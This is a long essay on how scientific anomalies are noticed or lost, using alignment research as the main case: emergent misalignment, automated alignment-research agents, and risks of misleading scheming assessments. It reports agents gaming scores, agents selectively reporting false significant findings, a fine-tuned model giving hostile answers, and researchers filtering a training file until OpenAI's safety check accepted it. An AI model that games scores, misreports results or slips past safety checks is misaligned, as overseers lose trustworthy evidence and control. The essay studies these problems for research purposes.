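Alignment research includes finding out how models misbehave, explaining why, training them to behave better and judging whether a model is safe to release. It has no equivalent of a proof checker, though researchers can score parts of it. For example, they can count how often a model agrees with a false statement because the user believes it. But they can't design such a test for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

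Three findings about neural networks, the type of program behind current AI systems, show how researchers have come across unexpected behaviour. Security researchers were already working towards one of these findings, but the other two depended heavily on luck.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers had expected a network that recognises objects well to ignore changes too small for a person to see. Christian Szegedy at Google used an optimiser to search for the changes that most increased a network's error, and found that invisible changes could make it give almost any answer.

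In Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, an interview with Alexandr Wang, Szegedy recalls finding the effect in 2011 and leaving it unpublished for almost two years, until his colleague Wojciech Zaremba wanted to write a paper. Goodfellow (2018) fits that account, giving a 2012 e-mail as Goodfellow's own first written record of the finding. The anomaly was therefore delayed at reporting, the last of the four steps.

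Losing Szegedy's finding would probably not have mattered for long. The finding surprised deep-learning researchers, but security researchers had been looking for ways to fool learning programs for years. Goodfellow also credits Battista Biggio with similar work in 2013. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the study of such attacks back to 2004 and argues that deep-learning researchers were rediscovering "well-known phenomena".

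A pipeline built to improve accuracy would have had no reason to run Szegedy's search, because his networks did well on the usual test, which uses new images from the same source as the training images. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker can choose unusual inputs and reuse one that works.

### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen problems long after a network has memorised its training examples. A team at OpenAI found it while studying how small networks learn arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In one experiment in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the team trained a network on half of all the division problems on a "clock" of 97 numbers and tested it on the other half. Networks often memorise their examples and then do badly on new problems. Engineers usually stop training at that point because further training rarely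 helps.

Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference in 2022 that a colleague had gone on holiday and forgotten to stop a training run. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the others learned from automatic testing that the network had become accurate on problems it hadn't been trained on. In the published division example, the network almost mastered its training problems within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving new ones before 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to almost master them. A pipeline that stopped once the network had memorised its examples would have done about a thousandth of the training needed.

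Power and colleagues chose the settings in that example to show how late the change can come, so it exaggerates how long training has to run. Most of their experiments stopped at 100,000 steps and used weight decay, a common technique for keeping a network's internal numbers small, which helped the network generalise. But the network never learned some of the arithmetic rules within its allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the possible problems.

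Grokking resembles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanised rubber more than Fleming's discovery of penicillin. The researchers were already studying how networks generalise, and the training run they forgot to stop scored extremely well on their own measure. A pipeline using that measure would have kept the result, and automatic testing made it hard to overlook. The danger was that a sensible rule for saving computer time would have ended the run before the result appeared.

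Other researchers then worked out what had happened. Neel Nanda analysed a simpler network and found that it was adding numbers by converting them into sines and cosines. Its performance had improved abruptly even though its internal workings had been changing gradually. This matters for alignment because researchers might be able to predict a sudden change in a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

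### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training, is the clearest case of an anomaly that researchers weren't looking for. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others connected with Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying whether models can describe their own habits. They had trained a model on examples of people choosing a gamble over a guaranteed sum, and it described its approach as "bold", although the training data never mentioned risk.

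Betley wanted to try the same thing with insecure code, meaning code that leaves a program open to hackers, to see whether a model trained to write it would know that it did so. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, he explains that the first attempt failed because OpenAI's checking system rejected the training file. The group had already submitted a paper on models' self-knowledge but decided to strengthen it with more experiments, so Betley tried again. He removed examples with giveaway names such as "evil_payload", had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each remaining example looked, and searched for the cut-off that would keep the most examples and still get the file accepted.

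The planned experiment worked. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100. While trying out the model, Betley also asked how well aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself 40 out of 100, much lower than the original model's rating. Betley writes that he doesn't know why he asked about alignment, since the experiment was about code.

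He told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. They then asked for its three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly hostile answer. In later tests, the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on selected questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this.

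Betley lists several ways the group could have missed the effect. It could have published without further experiments, or given up when OpenAI rejected the file. A slightly stricter check might have left too few examples, since the effect was very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000. In later tests, the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code, so a pipeline that ran its first experiments on that model to save money could easily have found nothing.

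One advantage of a pipeline would have been its ability to repeat a question many times. The final version of the "three thoughts" question produces a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer is 5 per cent after asking once, 40 per cent after asking ten times and 99 per cent after asking 100 times. Betley is sure he asked far fewer than 100 times. But repetition would have helped only if the question had been on the pipeline's list, and the list for this experiment would have been about code. The pipeline would then have reported that the model knew its code was insecure, which was true and interesting, and moved on to the next experiment.

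After the group published, other researchers easily found the effect. A team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training could reverse the effect. An agent could have run most of these follow-up studies, because researchers already knew what to measure.

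### Nine agents and a single score

Anthropic's first large test of automated alignment research, published in April 2026, gave its agents a precise measure from the start. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to teach a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

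gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the student is the strong model after learning from the weak one, its teacher, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a task in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents had separate workspaces but shared findings and code. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the weak-to-strong performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

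The human figure is a modest baseline, because the two researchers adjusted existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which lets some methods score well by luck. Testing methods on material the agents never used is fairer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on such material the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at code.

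Wen and colleagues then applied a method from the study to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, using Anthropic's own training systems, and measured an improvement of half a point, within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. Like Dunbar's biologists, they suspected their own procedure first, thinking they might have drawn out the larger model's preferences in too simple a way. They did not try the alternatives they had in mind, so the result is itself an unexplained anomaly.

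### Convergence and fixed workflows

The nine agents did well partly because each started with a different hint, such as to use tools for examining a model's internal workings or to give some training examples more weight. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without hints, the agents quickly settled on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own answers. These agents still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two humans, but much less than the agents with hints.

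Wen and colleagues measured this convergence by having Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculating the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on the same family, the entropy is zero. If each works on a different one, it is about 3.2 bits. Without assigned directions it fell early in the project, and with them it stayed high. The hypotheses that Bisht and colleagues collected were similar from the outset, whereas these agents also grew more alike as they worked.

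In early trials, Wen and colleagues made the agents follow a fixed sequence of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, testing and analysing. Agents without a set sequence did better. They first ran a quick, small test of the assumption behind an idea and started full training only if it held. Wen and colleagues made these comparisons in development runs and did not repeat them at full scale.

The same habit of quick testing did harm in the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, where agents dropped promising ideas after small failures. One likely reason for the difference is that agents in the April study had a score that let them learn within hours whether their next idea worked, so wrongly dropping one idea did little harm. The agents in the other projects had no such measure and could not tell whether the ideas they dropped would have worked.

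Two other findings from the early trials are relevant to anomalies. An agent that reads its training logs can see that a bad setting made a run fail, correct the setting and try again, while a search based only on scores may abandon the whole approach. Agents did best when they could browse everyone's findings in their own workspace rather than having to search a database. Wen and colleagues compare this to researchers who read widely and come across connections that a targeted search would miss.

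### Ten known failures

The second study, published in August 2026, covered many more problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, power seeking, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Researchers had already described all ten and built public benchmarks for them.

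Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured what fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed. The program combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

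The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Agents in both studies sometimes gamed the score. In the April study, they did so in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The researchers excluded the cases they found in both studies.

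For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether one compares average or best results. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap on average and the human ideas 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

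The agents again converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer one answer over another. This time the convergence did no visible harm. Groups that explored more widely did not score better, and starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help. Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could use only methods a language model judged to be novel. These agents matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the simulated audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

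The same judge rated the human ideas slightly less novel than the agents' ordinary winning methods, with scores of 36 against 39 for sycophancy and 41 against 42 for power seeking. A language model may be a poor judge of originality, but these scores do not support the assumption that a group of researchers would have explored more widely.

Convergence may still do more harm when the aim is to notice something new. Each training method has its own side effects, so a hundred versions of one method will mostly show the side effects of that method, even if one of them uses an excellent setting.

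### Why a high score says little about undefined failures

If a training method also changes a behaviour that the score doesn't measure, for better or worse, that change doesn't affect the score, and the agent has no reason to look into it. The two Anthropic studies are good evidence that agents can improve their scores on a measure that people have chosen, but the studies did not test whether agents notice a failure that nobody has defined.

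An undefined failure can look like a success. Suppose an agent trains a model to stop agreeing with users' false beliefs, and the training also makes the model contemptuous of people. A user says that the earth is flat, and the model replies that it isn't and that humans are too stupid to run their own affairs. A benchmark that checks only whether the model gave in will count this answer as correct. If the contempt makes the model less willing to agree with anyone, it will also raise the agent's score.

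Chen and colleagues describe the same limit. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so agents have no score to improve. One of their proposals is software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test. That would speed up the work after a discovery like Betley's, but somebody would still have to notice the first examples.

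Broad audits reduce this problem without removing it. Petri, the audit tool in the August study, holds conversations with a model in many simulated situations. It might have caught the insecure-code model, which gave hostile answers to ordinary questions. However, the main results covered the ten failures that Chen and colleagues chose, and a strange remark outside those categories would have counted only if somebody had read the conversation.

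### Undetected errors and misleading safety assessments

Missing a failure is more dangerous if people then use the research to decide whether a model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

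The argument starts from a plan several researchers have proposed. Each generation of AI helps to study the next and to estimate how likely it is to be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the new model and it helps to assess its successor. The plan works only if the estimates are accurate.

Some of the work behind such an estimate is crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as they can on whether a program runs. Other tasks are fuzzy, and human judgement is systematically unreliable on some of them. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model in a situation where it could do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real case. They also have to combine many results that may share the same mistake.

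The second task can go wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose we initially put the chance that a model is scheming at 50 per cent, and then ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study would always give that result if the model were safe, and half the time if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one study, and the chance is still 33 per cent.

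Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that agents' mistakes will be harder to catch:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Agents share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more alike.
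- They produce more research than people can check carefully.
- Their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

In most sciences, later work corrects errors like these. In alignment, people might discover the error only after they had deployed a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about future systems, and they do not measure how often the problem occurs. They accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models' intentions tend to appear in their written reasoning. Their central comparison would also need figures for how many errors reviewers miss in human research and in comparable automated research, which they do not give.

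### Does the argument cover lost anomalies?

Bowkis and colleagues write mainly about research that contains a mistake. A report that omits an anomaly, however, may contain only true statements. A report on the insecure-code experiment would have been accurate even if it had not mentioned the model's hostility. But an assessment that relied on such a report could be misleading if readers assumed that nothing strange had happened.

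If ten copies of an agent report nothing unusual, readers may take this as ten independent checks, but because the copies share weights, it is closer to one. Agents in both Anthropic studies converged on similar ideas, which makes it more plausible that copies would also miss the same anomalies. However, that convergence was in the ideas agents proposed, not in what they noticed in their results.

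The point about approval may apply even more strongly to anomalies than to mistakes. A careful reviewer can find a mistake in a report, but one who sees only the report can't object to an observation the agent left out. Reviewers may also prefer reports without unexplained results. If so, training on their reviews would teach agents to omit anomalies. This hasn't been tested, and reviewers who had the logs and rewarded agents for disclosing odd results could teach them to report anomalies instead.

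The volume of research is also a problem for anomalies, because recording one doesn't help if nobody reads the note. Agents' unfamiliar ways of thinking could lead them to miss things a person would find odd, but could also help them notice things people overlook, as one of Anthropic's agents did when it spotted repeats in viral DNA.

The argument is weakest on consequences. Most lost anomalies have nothing to do with safety, and losing them slows research without making an assessment wrong. Even a relevant one may turn up again in time. GPT-4o was already in wide use when Betley's group found that narrow training could make it broadly misaligned, and the delay did not cause a disaster. The case for worry depends on a future model being dangerous enough for one missed warning to matter, and on that warning being hard to find any other way.

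People also miss or neglect such warnings. Szegedy set his finding aside for almost two years, and Betley thinks his group could easily have missed its own. An assessment made only by people would therefore also have gaps, though different researchers would probably miss different things.

### Complete logs and freed researchers

Wen and colleagues, who support automation, reply that scientists usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed. Agents record every negative result and dead end by default, including each "this should have worked but didn't". Other researchers can search these records, and future agents can learn from them.

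This is an advantage at the first of the four steps, recording. Software can also read such records in full. Chen and colleagues had a model scan the logs of all 1,601 methods for faults they had specified. But a log contains only the measurements somebody chose to make. If nobody had asked the insecure-code model about its values, the log would have contained its rating of 15 for code security but not the 40. A stored copy of the trained model would be more useful, because people could ask it new questions years later, much as astronomers searched the Parkes recordings again for fast radio bursts.

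The other reply, from Wen and colleagues, is that researchers who work on clearly defined problems have less time for "the vaguer, riskier bets", where human judgement matters most. Agents are cheap enough to make handing them the clearly defined problems a realistic option. In the August study, an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150.

The discovery of emergent misalignment partly supports this reply. Betley treated the insecure-code experiment as a low priority and returned to it only because the group had given itself extra months. A researcher with no routine work would have more time for unplanned questions.

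But Betley was also doing routine work when he found the effect. He had cleaned the training file himself and was chatting with the finished model to see what it was like. An agent could now do all of that, and the researcher would read in a summary that the model could identify its code as insecure. How handing over such work affects the number of discoveries will depend on whether people spend the time they save using the models themselves or reading the agents' reports.

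## Deciding which anomalies to follow up

A pipeline that detects and records every odd result still can't investigate them all. Most anomalies are errors, and explaining each one takes researchers' time or time on an instrument. When physicists pursued two famous errors, N-rays in 1903 and faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011, they repeated the observations with the fault still present. In both cases, a different kind of check then settled the matter quickly.

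### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, was studying X-rays when he thought he saw a small electric spark brighten slightly. He attributed this to a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, researchers then reported that N-rays passed through wood and metal but not water, and that rabbits, frogs and the human brain emitted them. In *René Blondlot et les rayons N*, Bloch (1986) counts nearly 300 articles on N-rays by about 100 other researchers in three years.

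Many physicists saw nothing, and believers replied that the doubters' eyes were not sensitive enough. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and spent about three hours watching experiments and quietly interfering with them. Hines reprints Wood's letter to *Nature* in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* It describes four tests:

- Wood moved a hand in and out of the supposed beam and asked the observer to say when. The answers bore no relation to the movements.
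- He pointed the edge of an aluminium prism, which was supposed to bend the rays, to the left or the right. The observer and an assistant got it wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue.
- He removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on finding the rays in the same places.
- He swapped a steel file, supposedly a source of the rays, for a piece of wood. The observer still saw the effect.

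Even three trials with the prism were strong evidence that the observer was guessing. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight. Someone who could see the rays, and was right 95 per cent of the time, would get all three wrong one time in 8,000. The result was therefore 1,000 times more likely if the observer was guessing.

The hundreds of articles had not settled the question because most of the observations relied on the judgment of someone who knew what to expect. Wood suggested a further test, which he thought would take a day. It would use a dozen photographs, and the person exposing the plates would not know whether a screen meant to block the rays was in place. Within months of his letter almost nobody believed in N-rays, though Blondlot kept working on them for years. Physicists learned nothing about radiation from the episode, but it became a standard warning about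 observers who know which answer they want.

The chemist Irving Langmuir later listed six symptoms of what he called *Pathological Science*. Some are easy to check: the effect stays close to the limit of detection, its size hardly depends on its supposed cause, and believers answer each criticism with a new excuse. N-rays had all three. But an effect near the limit of detection can also be real, as Le Roux's measurement of 3 ± 2 K from the microwave background was. These symptoms are therefore a good reason to run a blind test before dismissing an anomaly.

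### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. Physicists built OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, to study how neutrinos change from one type to another. They also used it to time neutrinos sent from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner. After months of looking for a fault, the OPERA group announced the result in September 2011 and asked other physicists to examine it (CERN, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, 2011).

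The group had good reason to suspect an error. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, while OPERA measured its neutrinos as faster than light by about 25 parts in a million. But the supernova's neutrinos had far less energy, so the two results did not strictly contradict each other.

The group first repeated the measurement with a different beam. In the original experiment, each pulse of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell when within the pulse a particular neutrino had left, so the group had to match the overall pattern of arrivals to the pattern of departures. In the autumn of 2011, CERN spent two weeks sending pulses only three nanoseconds long. The 20 usable neutrinos from these pulses also arrived early. This ruled out a mistake in matching the patterns, but not a fault in the timing system, which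 the group had used again.

The main fault was a badly connected cable. A time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface travelled through 8.3 km of optical fibre to the detector's master clock. The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that the group measured the delay along this path in 2006 and 2007, by two methods that agreed, and found it 73 nanoseconds longer in December 2011. The poor connection let less light through, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. This set the detector's clock late, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. The master clock also ran fast by 124 nanoseconds per second, which partly cancelled the first error.

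Two neighbouring detectors confirmed that the problem was in OPERA's timing. One of them, ICARUS, had its own timing system and detected seven neutrinos from the short pulses, all travelling at the speed of light. Those seven measurements were more informative than OPERA's 15,000 because OPERA had timed its neutrinos through a faulty connection.

The other neighbour, LVD, stands about 160 metres from OPERA. Some cosmic-ray particles called muons come through the mountain almost horizontally and cross both detectors. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the two detectors' times for 306 of these muons. The difference shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when the group reconnected the cable. The search for such coincidences had begun as a study of cosmic-ray showers. Most of the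 muons had arrived before OPERA announced its result, so the stored data could probably have exposed the fault by then.

*A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* (Backović, 2016) puts the time from OPERA's announcement to the revelation of the error at roughly 190 days, although OPERA had named both suspected faults after five months. Meanwhile, theorists rushed out papers trying to reconcile the result with relativity. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that two of OPERA's leaders resigned after a majority of its board voted no confidence in them. The physicist Matthew Strassler asked why the group had not run the decisive checks before going public. Antonio Ereditato, one of the two who resigned, maintained that it was right to release an uncomfortable result for scrutiny and then look for the fault.

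The pursuit still had some value. The corrected speed agrees with that of light, and the measurement is about ten times as sensitive as those from earlier accelerator experiments.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to follow up an anomaly when

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the effect is real, V is its value if it is, and C is the cost of checking. A very unlikely effect can pass this test if it would be valuable enough or the check is cheap enough. Faster-than-light neutrinos were extremely unlikely, but they would have overturned a basic principle of physics, and measuring the delay in a fibre costs little.

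The rule so far omits the value of finding an error, such as a loose cable or a spoiled reagent, which protects every later result that depends on it. If this protection is worth A, the condition becomes p × V + (1 − p) × A > C. For the many failed predictions in an ordinary laboratory, the second term is probably larger than the first.

The chance p depends heavily on how common real effects are. Bayes's rule gives it as

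p = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of runs that contain a real effect, h is the share of those runs that the detector flags, and f is the share of ordinary runs that it flags by mistake. When b is tiny, even a small f produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose a pipeline makes 10,000 runs, four of which contain a real and unknown effect, and a detector flags 200 runs, including three of those four. Only 1.5 per cent of the flagged runs contain a real effect, even though the detector caught 75 per cent of the real effects and wrongly flagged only about 2 per cent of the ordinary runs.

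A full study of one flag takes 50 units of resources. Repeating the run takes one unit, removes 90 per cent of the false flags and keeps the real ones.

| Plan | Full studies | Total cost | Cost per real effect | Chance that a studied flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study every flag | 200 | 10,000 | 3,333 | 1.5% |
| Repeat every flag, then study the survivors | About 23 | About 1,350 | 450 | About 13% |

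If a real effect is worth 1,000 units, the first plan loses 7,000 and the second gains 1,650. Whether the detector is worth paying for therefore depends on whether a cheap check comes before the expensive one. Both plans miss the fourth effect because the detector never flagged it.

### Where the rule fails

The example assumes that real effects reappear when somebody repeats the run. A fast radio burst that flashes once will not, so a pipeline that relies on repeats would count it as a false flag. Other effects return only sometimes. One of the questions that revealed emergent misalignment drew a misaligned answer about 5 per cent of the time, so a single repeat would have missed the effect about 19 times out of 20. For events like these, the quick check has to be a second record of the same event, from another instrument or a stored sample.

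A repeat can also confirm an artefact, as the short-pulse test did at OPERA. Suppose 100 of the 197 false flags come from one loose cable, which affects the repeats as well. About 113 flags then survive, follow-up takes more than 5,800 units in total, and the chance that a surviving flag is real falls below 3 per cent. Comparing the flags with one another before studying each one can help. If all 100 come from the same instrument, a single study may explain them all. Plotting perytons by time of day helped astronomers in the same way.

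A good check would give different results under the rival explanations. Timing another 15,000 neutrinos with the same loose cable would have made OPERA's average more precise but no more trustworthy.

The value V is the hardest number to estimate because nobody knows what an unexplained effect is worth. Suppose the repeat wrongly removes one of the three real effects. Repeating first then finds two effects for about 1,300 units, while studying every flag finds three for 10,000, so the third effect costs about 8,700 more. That is far too much for a minor curiosity and very little for penicillin, and in 1928 nobody could reliably tell from Fleming's plate which it was. A laboratory that has no idea how the values differ can treat them as equal and start with the flags most likely to be real per unit of cost. This is a sensible default, but it favours anomalies that are easy to check.

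### How cheap AI labour changes the threshold

Rearranging the rule gives p = C/V, the lowest chance at which a flag is worth checking. If agents cut the cost of a check to a tenth, this minimum also falls to a tenth.

The saving is smaller when part of the cost isn't labour. In Anthropic's August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Suppose a full study costs 50 units, 40 for labour and ten for materials and machine time. If an agent can do the work as well in the same number of hours, labour falls to about one unit and the study costs 11. For an effect worth 1,000, the threshold drops from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, so even an unrepeated flag, with its 1.5 per cent chance, would be worth studying. Repeating first would still earn more until a full study cost hardly more than a repeat.

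Those figures would suit a project where most of the work is analysis. In a laboratory where each attempt takes months of furnace time, agents barely change the threshold for following up an anomaly.

Automation also makes claims easier to produce. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents could turn out publishable results faster than anybody can check them, and recommends using agents to try to refute hypotheses instead. Physicists have already produced explanations faster than evidence. In December 2015, two experiments at CERN reported hints of a new particle with a mass of about 750 gigaelectronvolts. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, reports that the hints prompted about 500 publications, although they never reached the field's standard for a discovery and did not recur in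 later data.

*Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of a book by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, defends the theorists, arguing that it is "perfectly rational" to examine a possible anomaly closely when a field has very little new data.

That is a fair defence of looking hard at the data, but most of the 500 papers could not help decide whether the particle existed. Only more collisions could do that, and the experiments were going to record them anyway.

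### Many agents testing many patterns

A search through enough patterns will find some that look real by chance. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect. Suppose 100 agents each test 20 patterns in data that contain no effects at all. About 100 of the 2,000 tests will be significant. If each agent reports only its best result, roughly 64 of the 100 agents will report a false discovery.

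In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54 to 98 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected from a sound test. An analyst who ran independent tests and reported only the best would need about 15 tests to reach 54 per cent and about 76 to reach 98 per cent.

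The request for something compelling probably encouraged this, and agents did not always search so selectively. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and model calls from the two long machine-learning projects described earlier and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a better story. Those agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them for negative ones.

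Statisticians have standard corrections for multiple testing. The simplest divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 2,000 tests and a threshold of 0.05, each result would need a p-value below 0.000025. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method is less strict and limits the expected share of false results among those reported. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) cites later versions for tests that arrive one after another, which suit a pipeline that tests continuously.

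Applying any of these corrections requires knowing which tests the agent ran or might have run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, finds that a typical pipeline does not record the comparisons an agent discards without reporting them. Some of the agents in Gunsilius and colleagues' study tried to correct their own results, but the corrections failed because the agents had seen the data before deciding which analyses to count.

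Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that would be impossible with a human analyst. They reset the agent, run it again on many subsamples of the data, and calculate

λ = (how often it picks the analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it picks the analysis overall)

Multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for the selection, by Bayes's rule. In an application to data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna took steps to limit its own search but still had a λ of 2.42 for significant results, which would raise a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate back to nearly 5 per cent. The correction requires many extra runs and works only if the agent chooses analyses in a stable way.

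A pipeline can use a looser threshold for choosing leads than for announcing discoveries. In the worked example, a full study that takes 50 units is worthwhile for an effect worth 1,000 whenever the chance that the effect is real is above 5 per cent. A list of leads that is 90 per cent false is therefore still worth pursuing, though it would be seriously misleading if published as findings. Applying the strict correction too early would avoid some wasted studies but lose weak signals that a small repeat study could have confirmed.

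### Does fixing the analysis in advance suppress surprises?

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by preregistering, which means writing down the hypothesis, the data and the test before seeing any results. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that fully specifying the analysis would remove the agent's opportunity to select, but object that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful.

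Preregistration can allow unplanned analysis by labeling the planned test as confirmatory and everything else as exploratory. The label matters because a p-value loses its usual meaning when a hypothesis is tested on the same data that suggested it. Under a preregistered plan, Betley's unplanned question about human values would have counted as exploratory and the model's answer as a reason to run new tests, but the discovery would otherwise have been the same.

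A written prediction also stops an agent from deciding afterwards that it had expected an odd result all along.

Fixing the procedure does suppress surprises when the plan also specifies what to throw away or when to stop, as the 48-hour rule in Marshall's laboratory did. It also suppresses them when the plan leaves no budget for unplanned work, or when an agent interprets "run the planned analysis" as an order to run nothing else. A plan that fixes the test but keeps the rejected data avoids losing the surprises in that data. These arguments rest on individual cases, so they don't show how many surprises preregistered projects lose compared with others.

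Splitting the data is another way to combine exploration with a fair test. The agent searches one half freely, writes down what it has found, and only then gets access to the other half. If it tries 1,000 patterns and none is real, about 50 will look significant in the first half, but only two or three of those will also pass in the second. However, each half contains fewer examples of anything rare, and both halves share any fault in the instrument. An event that happened only once can't be confirmed this way, because it appears in only one half. The agent should report it as a single unexplained observation and keep the raw record, so that somebody can compare it with the next one.

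## Designing a pipeline that keeps useful surprises

Quick checks can sort anomalies only if the pipeline has kept them and flagged them as odd. A builder can make this more likely by adding six things to an ordinary pipeline: a complete record, written predictions, a separate detector, a search for surprises, a follow-up budget and scheduled reviews by experts. Teams in particle physics, radio astronomy and AI research have tried most of these, though not all six together. Any of the six can fail unnoticed, so each needs a warning sign that somebody checks.

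### 1. Keep the raw data and log every exclusion

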